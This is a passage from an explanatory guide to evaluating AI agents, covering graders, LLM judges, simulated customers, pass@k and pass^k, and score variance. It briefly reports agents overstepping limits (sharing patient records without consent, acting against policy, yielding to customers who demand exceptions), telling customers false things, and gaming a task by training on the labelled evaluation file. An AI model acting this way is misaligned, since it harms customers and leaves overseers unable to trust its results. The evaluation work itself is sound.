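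Much of this concerns what the agents said. In the airline tasks, actions against policy made up only 24% to 35% of the violations. Telling a customer something false is a real fault, but checking the order of tool calls would not have caught it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats every violation as equally serious.

Two other studies show how much the choice of rules matters. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, 921 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome, but 254 of those broke a procedural rule. In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a necessary permission, and the most common permission failure across all runs was exchanging patient information without consent. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 trials that had earned a perfect score on τ-bench's successor, a much higher rate, but its rules include confirmations,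 checks after each action and the use of mandatory tools. Breaking such a rule can be harmless, as when an agent works out a sum correctly without the required calculator, whereas sharing a patient's records without consent is unacceptable whatever the outcome.

A check on the final state combined with a few hard rules answers both concerns. The trial passes only if the final state is one of the acceptable ones and the agent has broken none of the rules. Three trials of the kettle task show the effect:

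- The agent fetches the policy before it asks for the postcode, then issues the correct refunds. It passes, although a fixed sequence would have failed it.
- The agent issues the correct refunds and asks for the postcode afterwards. The database looks right, but the trial fails on a hard rule.
- The agent follows the reference solution's order exactly but sends all £40 to the card. The check on the final state fails it.

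Anthropic's sample refund task comes close to this design. It checks the database and requires calls for identity verification, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation, but it doesn't prescribe their order. The shop needs one constraint on order. The agent must verify the customer's identity before it issues the refund, because the check is useless afterwards.

A rule belongs on the list if the shop would reject a trial for breaking it even when the customer got the right refund. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between three kinds of check. Critical checks test the result itself, process checks test whether the agent followed a rule about method, and administrative checks test packaging, such as the format of a file. The paper separates them because a benchmark may give zero for failing any of the three, and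 that score doesn't show whether the work was wrong.

Most hard rules will concern actions that change something. Cuadron and colleagues found that these actions made up only 14% to 18% of steps in τ-bench. Each difference of one between the agent's count of these actions and the reference solution's was associated with 55% to 96% lower odds of success, compared with at most 19% lower for lookups. The comparison is partly circular because τ-bench grades the database, which lookups don't change, but it still suggests that a grader can ignore lookups unless they expose private data.

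### Tests that need no exact answer

Some requests have no reference answer to grade against. A shop may not know exactly how much compensation to give for a parcel that arrives two weeks late, but it knows the amount shouldn't depend on the customer's spelling. Metamorphic tests can check this by comparing related runs.

Language researchers took up this kind of testing before agents became common. They had mostly judged models by accuracy on held-out examples, which can hide systematic faults. In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method that borrowed black-box testing from software engineering and has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer, such as whether a model recognises "I didn't love the food" as negative. An invariance test changes something irrelevant, such as the name of a city in a complaint about an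 airline, and requires the same answer. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding an insult to a review must not make the model rate it as more positive. In one of their studies, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs.

The shop can apply the same ideas to whole conversations:

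- **Rewording.** The complaint is the same but the customer is terse, chatty or makes spelling mistakes. The refund should not change.
- **Irrelevant detail.** The account contains an extra order for a toaster. The refund for the kettle should not change.
- **Price.** The kettle cost £80 instead of £40, with the same split between card and voucher. Each refund should double.
- **Date.** The delivery date moves from 6 days ago to 45. The agent should refuse where it previously paid.

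A single changed answer is enough to fail a text classifier on a rewording test, but not an agent. If an agent succeeds half the time, its results on the original and reworded versions will differ in half of all pairs, even if the wording has no effect. The shop must therefore run each version several times and compare success rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested five rewordings of each task and found that many models were sensitive to wording, although most handled injected tool errors well.

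Someone also has to check the rewordings, because a language model writing them might drop the order number and make the task harder. Invariance doesn't show that the agent is correct, since an agent that refuses every customer passes every rewording test. The shop should therefore run ordinary outcome checks as well.

### Simulated customers and their mistakes

With a simulated customer, the shop can run hundreds of conversations overnight and vary the customer's temperament. *AgentLens* runs each scenario once with a relaxed user who offers no help and once with a frustrated, slightly rude one. Both users have the same goal, and neither deliberately misleads the agent.

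In a manual review, *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found that only 4 of 312 simulated user replies were wrong, or 1.3%. These errors accumulate over a conversation, however. If they were independent, about 6% of conversations with five such replies would contain at least one. The agent's score also depends on which model plays the user. On one of the benchmark's measures, the same agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5. Upgrading the simulator may therefore change an agent's score even if the agent stays the same.

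A simulator can also write plausible messages throughout a conversation and still behave unlike a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulators were more uniform and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, objected less when a conversation went wrong, and often gave higher ratings. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that results depend on the simulator's model, and that the gap between simulated and human users varies with task difficulty.

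Testing only with cooperative customers can hide an agent's weaknesses. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models scored roughly the same on the benchmark's usual metric. A test suite for a refund agent should therefore include customers who argue.

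A simulator's mistake can produce a false pass as well as a false failure. Cao and colleagues found that the simulator sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not carry out the action. Some trials passed by accident as a result.

The shop should check both passes and failures for trials in which the simulated customer departed from its instructions, and discard those trials. If staff investigate only failures, they will discard trials in which the customer's mistakes hurt the agent but keep those in which the mistakes helped it, so the score will rise even though the agent has not improved. The shop still needs a sample of conversations with real people before it claims that the agent works for its customers.

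### Checking and correcting an LLM judge

Evaluators should test an LLM judge before relying on its verdicts. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each question and letting it answer "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. Kirgis and colleagues recommend refining the judge's instructions on one set of logs and then comparing its verdicts with people's on another set, so that the instructions don't fit only the logs used to refine them.

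People's verdicts are also imperfect. *AgentLens* reports that long coding logs were exhausting to grade, and that in small, informal trials the judge agreed with the annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Two people should therefore grade some of the same logs before the shop treats either person's grades as the standard.

Suppose staff grade 200 trials by hand and find 100 good and 100 bad. The judge passes 95 of the good ones, so its sensitivity is 95%. It also passes 30 of the bad ones, so its specificity, the share of bad trials that it correctly fails, is 70%. If the agent's true success rate is θ, the judge's pass rate *p* will be:

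*p* = 0.95θ + 0.30(1 − θ) = 0.30 + 0.65θ

Rearranging gives θ = (*p* − 0.30) / 0.65. If the judge passes 80% of trials, the true rate is about 77%. These figures are close because the judge's mistakes partly cancel at this level. For an agent with a true rate of 40%, the judge would pass 56% of trials. A real improvement of 10 points raises the judge's pass rate by only 6.5 points, which makes the improvement harder to detect.

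*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general version, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected score with a confidence interval, because the judge's error rates are estimates. With 100 bad trials, the judge's specificity could plausibly be from 61% to 79%, and that uncertainty alone puts the corrected score between 73% and 80%. With 20 bad trials, the corrected score would range from roughly 67% to 82%. A team whose agent usually succeeds must deliberately collect failures to get a useful estimate of how often the judge misses them.

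Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline trials that their judge had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with it in about 94% to 95% of cases. False alarms are therefore unlikely to account for their result, but this check doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, because it covered only flagged trials.

In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that monitored transaction agents in live use caught about a fifth of the defect patterns that human reviewers identified. In one batch it flagged nothing, although reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula can't correct for this, because when the judge flags nothing, it estimates the defect rate as zero or below.

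When a judge compares two versions of an agent, it may also make different errors on each, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses. Suppose both versions of the shop's agent truly succeed 70% of the time, but the new one writes more confident messages, and the judge passes 45% of its bad trials instead of 30%. The judge will report 75.5% for the old version and 80% for the new. If the shop corrects both scores with the old error rates, it gets 70% and 77%, so the correction widens the false gap from 4.5 points to about 7. The shop can avoid this by having people grade some trials from each version. The example is realistic, since Sediqin and colleagues cite research in which judges gave too much weight to confident language.

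### Faulty graders in published benchmarks

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a new scaffold alone raised the score to 78%, and corrections to the grading added the remaining 17 points. The scaffold's effect depended on the model, since the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the original scaffold.

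The grading fault came from a sensible attempt to allow for variation between runs. The benchmark accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range based on the spread of results from three manual runs of each task. When all three results were identical, the spread was zero, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Anthropic gives the example of 96.12, which was marked wrong because the reference answer was 96.124991 followed by further digits. Other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation. In total, the team regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one that depended on a dataset no longer online. These faults had attracted little attention when the best agents scored around 20%, because most failures then were genuine.

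τ-bench's 50 airline tasks had more serious problems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* puts the number of faulty tasks that Cuadron and colleagues found at 24. In one, the answer key issued a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allowed compensation only if the customer changed or cancelled the booking. An agent that obeyed the policy therefore failed. Kirgis and colleagues audited the same tasks separately and counted 25 faulty ones, of which nine had answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer and eight had database or grading errors. The maintainers issued corrected task sets in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

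When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent could pass five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The increase reflects the smaller set of tasks more than anything about the agents, since the average agent passed about 10 of 50 tasks this way before the change and about 10 of 25 after it. The removed tasks had contributed almost nothing but failures, which is unsurprising because the audit had begun by looking for tasks that nearly every agent failed.

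An audit of failures can't reveal that a grader is too lenient. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* mentions that τ-bench had counted empty responses as successes. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, a correction to the scoring cut one small model's result on the airline tasks from 93.3% to 28.7%. Strict answer keys had lowered the scores of strong agents while lenient scoring raised the score of a weak one, so the errors did not cancel out in a comparison between models.

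Answer keys have bugs, like any other code and data. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes a set of office tasks in which agents that copied the text faithfully failed all ten email tasks, because the prompt and the answer key represented line breaks differently. Another task was to find the person with the fewest overdue jobs, but its answer key left out everyone who had none.

Unit tests for the grader can catch faults like these. The shop can store a few logs of good and bad kettle refunds, including one valid trial that takes an unusual route and one in which the agent does nothing, and run the grader on them whenever someone edits the grader. If the grader is code, these tests are repeatable and need little compute, so they can run in the normal CI/CD pipeline on every change. The shop will find more cases to add as it reads the logs of new trials.

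## How many runs to make and what to report

The shop now has 50 tasks and tested graders, and it must decide how many trials of each task to run. With one trial per task, the agent has an even chance of passing each of the 25 unreliable tasks, so the same agent could well score 70% one evening and 80% the next. More trials narrow that range but cost more, and the number the shop needs depends on what it wants to claim.

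### Three ways to summarise repeated trials

Evaluators usually report one or more of three measures. pass@1 is the average chance that a single trial succeeds. pass@k is the chance, averaged over tasks, that at least one of *k* trials of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the average chance that all *k* succeed. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) credit the standard estimator of pass@k to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write code, and pass^k to the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench.

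Suppose an agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, and let C(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*. The estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose the agent succeeds in 8 out of 10 trials, and *k* is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten trials. In 56 of them, all three trials succeeded, so pass^3 is 56/120, or about 0.47. Only two trials failed, so every choice of three includes at least one success, and pass@3 is 1.0. But if the true success rate is 80%, three attempts will still all fail 0.8% of the time.

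Cubing the observed rate instead of using the counting formula gives 0.8³, or 0.51, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. For example, if an agent succeeds half the time, its true pass^2 is 25%. Two trials will both succeed a quarter of the time, and exactly one will succeed half the time. Squaring the observed rate gives 1 when both succeed, 0.25 when one does and 0 when neither does, for an average of 37.5%. The counting formula gives 1 when both succeed and 0 otherwise, for the correct average of 25%.

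Both formulas assume that the trials are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier trials don't change the outside world for later ones, which is another reason to restore the database before every trial.

### Which measure suits which use

pass@k is useful where somebody can recognise a good attempt and throw away the bad ones cheaply. A coding agent can make five attempts at a bug fix, run the project's tests on each and keep one that passes. A refund agent can't work this way, because a second attempt doesn't recall money already sent to the wrong card.

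Ordinary pipelines often use a version of pass@k without naming it. A pipeline that retries a failing test up to twice and accepts any pass is applying pass@3. Under that rule, each of the shop's unreliable tasks would pass 87.5% of the time, but a customer with the same problem would get the right refund only half the time.

pass@1 is the best guide to the share of customers the agent will serve correctly, provided that the tasks resemble real requests. pass^k measures whether the agent treats the same case the same way every time. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on business-management software, runs each task five times and reports pass^5. It leaves out pass@k on the grounds that engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than whether one of many retries succeeds.

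How often an agent must be right depends on whether a person checks its work. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to act alone, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Whether an agent appears to have improved can also depend on the measure. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after additional training, on about 500 tasks from five business settings such as booking and banking support. The average pass rate rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the setting. At pass@5, however, the overall difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost disappeared. The training had mostly made the model succeed more often at tasks it could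 already solve sometimes, which helps a customer who asks once but makes little difference to a developer who can make 20 attempts.

### Why the average can't be raised to a power

An average pass rate of 75% is compatible with very different agents:

| Success rates behind the 75% average | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on every task | 98% | 42% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 50% on the rest (the shop's agent) | 94% | 56% |
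| 100% on three quarters of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 75% | 75% |

Cubing the average gives 42%, which is correct only when all tasks are equally hard. The shop must compute pass^3 for each task and then average the results. For its own agent, the reliable half of the tasks scores 100% and the other half 12.5%, for an average of 56%. The true figure is never below the cubed average, because the easy tasks tend to pass all three runs.

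For any of these agents, 42% is the chance of correctly serving three customers whose problems are chosen at random, since each customer has a 75% chance of a correct result. In contrast, pass^3 is the chance of correctly serving three customers with the *same* problem. A manager who reads pass^3 as the chance of handling three randomly chosen cases without a mistake will be too optimistic.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how far real coding agents are from having equal success rates across tasks, using their ten runs of each configuration:

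| | DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | Devstral-2, nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| pass@5 | 52.9% | 76.2% |
| pass^5 | 15.5% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 (at least one success in five trials) would be 88% and its pass^5 (five successes in five trials) about 0.5%. In a typical set of five trials, it instead solves about 16% of the tasks every time, fails about 47% every time and gives mixed results on the other 37%. Devstral-2 gives mixed results on about 27% of them.

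Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound on performance and pass^k a pessimistic one. When an agent succeeds only some of the time on some tasks, a larger *k* raises pass@k and lowers pass^k. A team can therefore make the same agent look better or worse by changing *k*, so it should choose *k* before seeing the results.

### Where the error in a score comes from

A measured score of 75% could have been different if the agent had had better or worse luck on the same tasks, or if the shop had written different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu derive the contribution of each source of variation from the law of total variance, a standard result in probability.

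Suppose the suite has *M* tasks, each with *N* trials, and write ρ for the agent's true success rate on a task.

1. One trial has a variance of ρ(1 − ρ). This is 0.25 for a task at 50% and zero for a task at 100%.
2. Averaging *N* trials of each task and then averaging over *M* tasks divides this noise by *MN*.
3. Even with unlimited trials, another set of *M* tasks would have had another average. If the true rates have a variance of τ² across all tasks of this type, this adds τ²/*M*.

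The variance of the score is therefore:

Var = τ²/*M* + (average of ρ(1 − ρ)) / (*MN*)

The shop's agent has rates of 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 from the average, so τ² is 0.0625. The average of ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.125. With one trial per task, the variance is (0.0625 + 0.125)/50, or 0.00375. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is the square root of the variance, or 6.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the measured score.

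| Trials per task | Standard error for these 50 tasks | Standard error for all such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.5 |

The middle column leaves out τ²/*M* because the tasks are fixed and only the agent's results on them vary between trials. The right-hand column applies when the shop wants to say how the agent handles refund requests in general. In that case, running more trials per task soon does little to reduce the error, which can't fall below 3.5 points unless the shop writes more tasks.

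*New Report*, NIST's summary of its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, draws the same distinction. It calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". According to the summary, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A team that always tests the same 50 tasks can measure precisely how its agent does on them and still know little about how it will handle the next customer's request.

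Two recent benchmarks illustrate the two choices. *BC-Bench* computes its interval from the spread of five complete runs, and says that this covers only the agent's variation on a fixed set of tasks. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on biological data analysis with three attempts per task, averages the attempts at each task and then computes the interval across tasks, on the grounds that repeated attempts at one task are not independent samples of the benchmark. Both methods are reasonable, but their intervals measure different things, so a reader comparing them needs to know which method produced each one.

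A common mistake is to pool all the trials as if they were independent. With five trials on each of the 50 tasks, the shop has 250 results, and the textbook formula for independent results gives a standard error of 2.7 points. That is too large for a claim about the 50 tasks and much too small for a claim about refund requests in general. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 trials each and found that pooling gave an error of 2.5 points, when the correct figure for the wider population was 7.3.

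The right-hand column also depends on the tasks being a random sample of the requests that matter. The shop took many of its tasks from past complaints, so its sample probably isn't random, and extra trials won't correct this. Closely related tasks also add less information than unrelated ones. For example, five rewordings of the kettle complaint will tend to succeed or fail together.

### More tasks or more trials

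If the shop can run 250 conversations, it could run 50 tasks five times each or 250 tasks once. The standard error for refund requests in general would be 4.2 points with 50 tasks and 2.7 with 250. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that, for a fixed total number of trials, using more tasks reduces the error from the choice of tasks, while the noise from the agent's randomness between runs of the same task stays the same. They recommend using every available task before repeating any.

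That advice is right for estimating an average, but it doesn't account for the staff time needed to write and check each new refund task, whereas another trial takes only computing time. With one trial per task, the shop also can't measure consistency. It can't tell a task the agent always completes from one it completes half the time, and it needs at least three trials per task to estimate pass^3.

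Three trials per task give an unbiased but imprecise estimate of pass^3, because each task then counts as either 0 or 1. For the shop's 50 tasks, the standard error of pass^3 is 3.3 points with three trials per task and 1.3 with ten. Published evaluations mostly use trial counts at the lower end of that range. *EpiBench* uses three attempts, and *BC-Bench* and the Princeton researchers use five.

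Five trials will usually expose a task that succeeds half the time, since it has only a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five. But a task that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all five, and the shop would need 29 trials to bring that chance below 5%. The shop should run five trials of every task, then more of those where an error would be expensive. It should keep the results of the extra trials separate or weight all tasks equally, so that the tasks it repeats most don't dominate the average.

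### How much real agents vary

*AgentLens* reports running the same coding agent five times on 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. The team chose GLM-5.1 as a mid-range model that would reveal any instability. The overall quality index, which averages six measures on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 between runs.

The individual results were much less steady. Fifteen of the 32 combinations passed the automatic checks in all five runs, one failed in all five, and 16 gave mixed results. That is half the suite, which is more than the "small set of unstable points" where *AgentLens* says the variation is concentrated. The index hid this variation partly because good and bad luck on different scenarios cancelled out, and partly because the automatic checks make up only a sixth of the index, though they still accounted for about 60% of its variance. The published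 counts give the agent a pass@1 of 72.5% and a pass^5 of 47% on those checks. A steady average is therefore weak evidence that a particular user will get the same result twice.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) expresses how consistent an agent is within each task. Researchers in psychology and medicine use it to measure, for instance, how far repeated ratings of the same patient agree. Mustahsan and colleagues apply it to agents, with the same two variances as before:

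ICC = τ² / (τ² + average of ρ(1 − ρ))

An ICC of 1 means that each task gives the same result on every run, as with the agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest. The ICC is 0 when all tasks have the same success rate, as with the agent that has a 75% chance on every task, so knowing the task doesn't help to predict the result. The shop's agent has an ICC of 0.0625/0.1875, or 0.33.

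Mustahsan and colleagues ran 64 trials per question on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions at three levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% of questions correctly and had an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly and had an ICC of 0.63. A language model graded the answers, and responses that took longer than two minutes counted as wrong, so some of the inconsistency may have come from the grader or a slow service. The ICC estimate settled after 8 to 16 trials on more structured questions but needed at least 32 on complex ones. With few trials, chance widens the spread of success rates across tasks, so the estimate tends to be too high unless the analyst corrects for this.

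They recommend the ICC as a tiebreaker between agents of similar accuracy. This works because, at the same pass@1, the variances between and within tasks always have the same sum, so a higher ICC must mean less variation within tasks. They also say that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too, but that rule can fail. Suppose the shop improves its agent until it succeeds 95% of the time on every task. Then pass@1 rises from 75% to 95% and pass^3 from 56% to 86%, but the ICC falls from 0.33 to 0 because the tasks no longer differ in success rate. For this purpose, pass^k is easier to interpret, and a list of success rates by task is better still.

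In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task in much more depth. The agent received a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and had to improve it. They scored the resulting program on a million flights the agent never saw. The score was the chance that the program ranked a late flight above a punctual one. They tested three agents with two models each and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

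The original program scored 0.715. The six pairings' average scores ranged from 0.736 to 0.746, a spread of 0.0095, while the typical standard deviation between runs of a single pairing was 0.0107. Rerunning one pairing therefore changed the score about as much as switching to another. With three runs of each, the pairing with the lower average scored higher in 28% to 44% of possible comparisons on the same model.

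Three runs were still useful for getting a good program. Keeping the best of three attempts, chosen on data the agents were allowed to use, raised the typical final score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the difference between the worst and best pairings. But the selection had to exclude runs that broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on the labelled evaluation file. Ten of the 312 runs broke these rules, including the seven with the highest scores. An attempt that breaks the rules will therefore often be a team's highest-scoring one.

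The 52 repeats gave a precise average for this one task, but that didn't mean the result would hold elsewhere. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the original remained.

### Failures that haven't happened yet

Some failures are too serious to average with other results. Suppose the shop wants to know how often its agent refunds someone before checking the postcode, and the agent never does so in 300 trials. The usual estimates of the failure rate and its standard error are then both zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a perfect record doesn't prove the true probability is zero or one.

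An agent that sometimes breaks the rule can still pass every trial. If it breaks the rule with probability *f* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failure in 300 trials is (1 − *f*)<sup>300</sup>, which is 4.9% when *f* is 1%. So 300 clean trials rule out failure rates above about 1% at the 95% level, but they don't rule out lower rates. In general, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean trials. At a 1% failure rate, a shop with 2,000 refund requests a week would still make about 20 refunds a week without a proper identity check. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials.

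A Bayesian estimate also avoids the false certainty. *Don't Pass@𝑘* starts from a prior, a statement of which success rates are plausible before any trials, and updates it with the results. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand, ten successes in ten trials give an estimate of 11/12, or 92%, with a 95% probability that the true rate is above 76%. The method can also handle more than two kinds of result, such as correct, partly correct and refused. The choice of prior affects the estimate when there are few trials, so a report should state the prior.

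For very rare failures, rerunning the same tasks is inefficient. The shop could instead have the scaffold block every refund until the postcode check has succeeded, and test that block like any other code.

### Trials that share a cause

The limit of 1% assumed 300 independent trials, but the shop would get its 300 by running 50 tasks six times each. Suppose the agent always skips the postcode check when a customer replies from a different email address, and never skips it otherwise. If none of the 50 tasks includes such a reply, running each task six times reveals no more about the fault than running it once. In this extreme case the shop effectively has 50 observations, and the fault could affect about 6% of the kinds of request it receives.

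Trials run on the same day can also share conditions that affect their results. Suppose a payment service is slow one day in five, and the agent always fails a certain task on slow days and always succeeds on other days. Its long-run success rate is 80%. If the shop runs ten trials in one evening, it will get either ten successes or ten failures, and either result will look very precise. The chance that three trials all succeed is 80% if they run on the same day, but 51% if they run on separate days. A customer who retries ten minutes after a failure will fail again, so a pass@3 computed from trials on separate days would greatly overstate the value of retrying.

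*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that repeated runs may share conditions, such as a common prompt template or the state of a cache. It proposes comparing pass^k with the average success rate raised to the power *k* and investigating a large gap before treating the trials as independent. Tasks differ in difficulty, so a gap is normal across a whole suite, and the comparison is more informative within one task. The shop can spread a task's trials over several days and times of day, then check whether failures cluster.

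Unannounced changes to a hosted model are another shared condition. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could not rule them out, but in one part of their study they compared the first and second halves of the runs and found the same average to four decimal places. That check is easy to copy, although it can't detect a change made before the study or changes whose effects cancelled out during it.

### What a result should state

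A conventional test report can list the tests, mark each as passed or failed and name the version of the code. A report on an agent needs more, because another team can't interpret a score of 75% without knowing the tasks and the number of trials. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance on automated evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers agents and has a section on analysis and reporting. In a comment on the draft, Princeton University researchers say it treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want NIST to make repeated trials a basic requirement and to ask for each task's variance across runs.

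They argue that two agents with the same accuracy can need different treatment, and only results by task can distinguish them. If an agent always fails on voucher refunds, the shop can send those requests to staff until it has fixed the agent. It can't do this if the agent fails on different requests each time, because there is no particular group to send.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes recording, for each trial, at least the task, trial number, software versions, budget, number of steps, how the trial ended and the full configuration, including the model, prompts, tools and memory. It also recommends reporting the cost per success, including failed attempts and staff time. If a conversation costs £0.20 and each failure takes £2 of staff time to repair, an agent with a 75% success rate costs £0.70 per request on average. Dividing by 0.75 gives £0.93 per success.

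The shop's report could then read as follows:

> On 10–14 June we ran the refund agent (model, prompt and scaffold versions attached; temperature 1) on 50 tasks, ten trials each, spread over five days. We restored the database before every trial. The agent's pass@1 was 75%, with a 95% interval of 72–78% for these 50 tasks and 67–83% for similar refund requests, if the tasks are representative. Its pass^3 was 56%. The agent passed every trial of 25 tasks. The other 25 all involve complications such as vouchers or duplicate orders, and we attach their individual success rates. In 500 trials the agent never issued a refund before the postcode check, but if the trials were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. We tested no customers who wrote from a different email address.

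## Measuring behaviour across a multi-step task

The shop's agent needs about five steps to refund a kettle, but other agents take hundreds, and each step can go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its probability of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%. At 99.9% per step, the probability rises to 95%.

### Why step errors don't simply multiply

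Raising an agent's average step accuracy to the power of the number of steps can make the agent look much worse than it is. The calculation treats any wrong step as a failed task, but agents sometimes notice a mistake and repair it. For an agent that gets 1% of steps wrong, the calculation predicts that it will complete 61% of 50-step tasks. If the agent immediately repaired half of its mistakes, it would complete 78%. Errors also cluster, because one misreading can spoil the steps that follow. If the same 1% of wrong steps came in groups of five, a new group would begin at only 0.2% of steps, and about 90% of tasks would contain no mistakes.

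*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses the product of per-step success rates only as a baseline, and collects evidence that errors tend to follow earlier errors. An early coding agent based on GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its file edits, but that rate fell to 57.2% once an edit had failed. Difficulty could explain some of the gap, because a hard edit is likely to fail twice. In an experiment that gives better evidence, researchers gave a model the plan and knowledge it needed, then planted wrong answers in its earlier output, and its accuracy on later steps fell.

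*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how such errors spread. An agent stores a wrong identifier or a faulty table early on, later steps reuse it as if it were correct, and the agent makes local repairs instead of rechecking its assumptions. If the shop's agent picks the wrong kettle order at its second step, it can carry out every remaining step properly and still refund £35 for a kettle that works.

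How often an agent recovers from errors can matter as much as how often it makes them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive.

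The same study used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven of them, and no response fully removed the error. That last result is weak evidence of how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failed runs and most successful recoveries would be in successful ones. No person checked a sample of the annotations.

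*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found no validated general theory of how performance declines with task length. For now, a team that wants to know how its agent handles 200-step tasks has to test it on tasks of that length.

### Credit for part of the task

Pass rate is a poor measure of how far an agent gets when it rarely finishes a task. Milestone scoring gives the agent credit for each part it completes. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on office work in 23 real web applications, such as accounting and customer-records programs. Most of the 106 tasks took more than 100 steps. Each task had weighted checkpoints that described the final state of the applications or a finished document, so agents could take any path to the result. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 43.9% of the available credit but passed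 every checkpoint in only 3.8% of the tasks.

Shi and colleagues explain this gap by multiplying the pass rates of individual checkpoints. An agent that passes each of 12 checkpoints 95% of the time would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. This calculation assumes that checkpoints are independent, but they tend to pass and fail together, partly because some tasks are easier than others and partly because one mistake can fail several checkpoints. If each of ten checkpoints had an independent 44% chance of passing, an agent would pass all ten about 0.03% of the time, far less often than Shi and colleagues observed.

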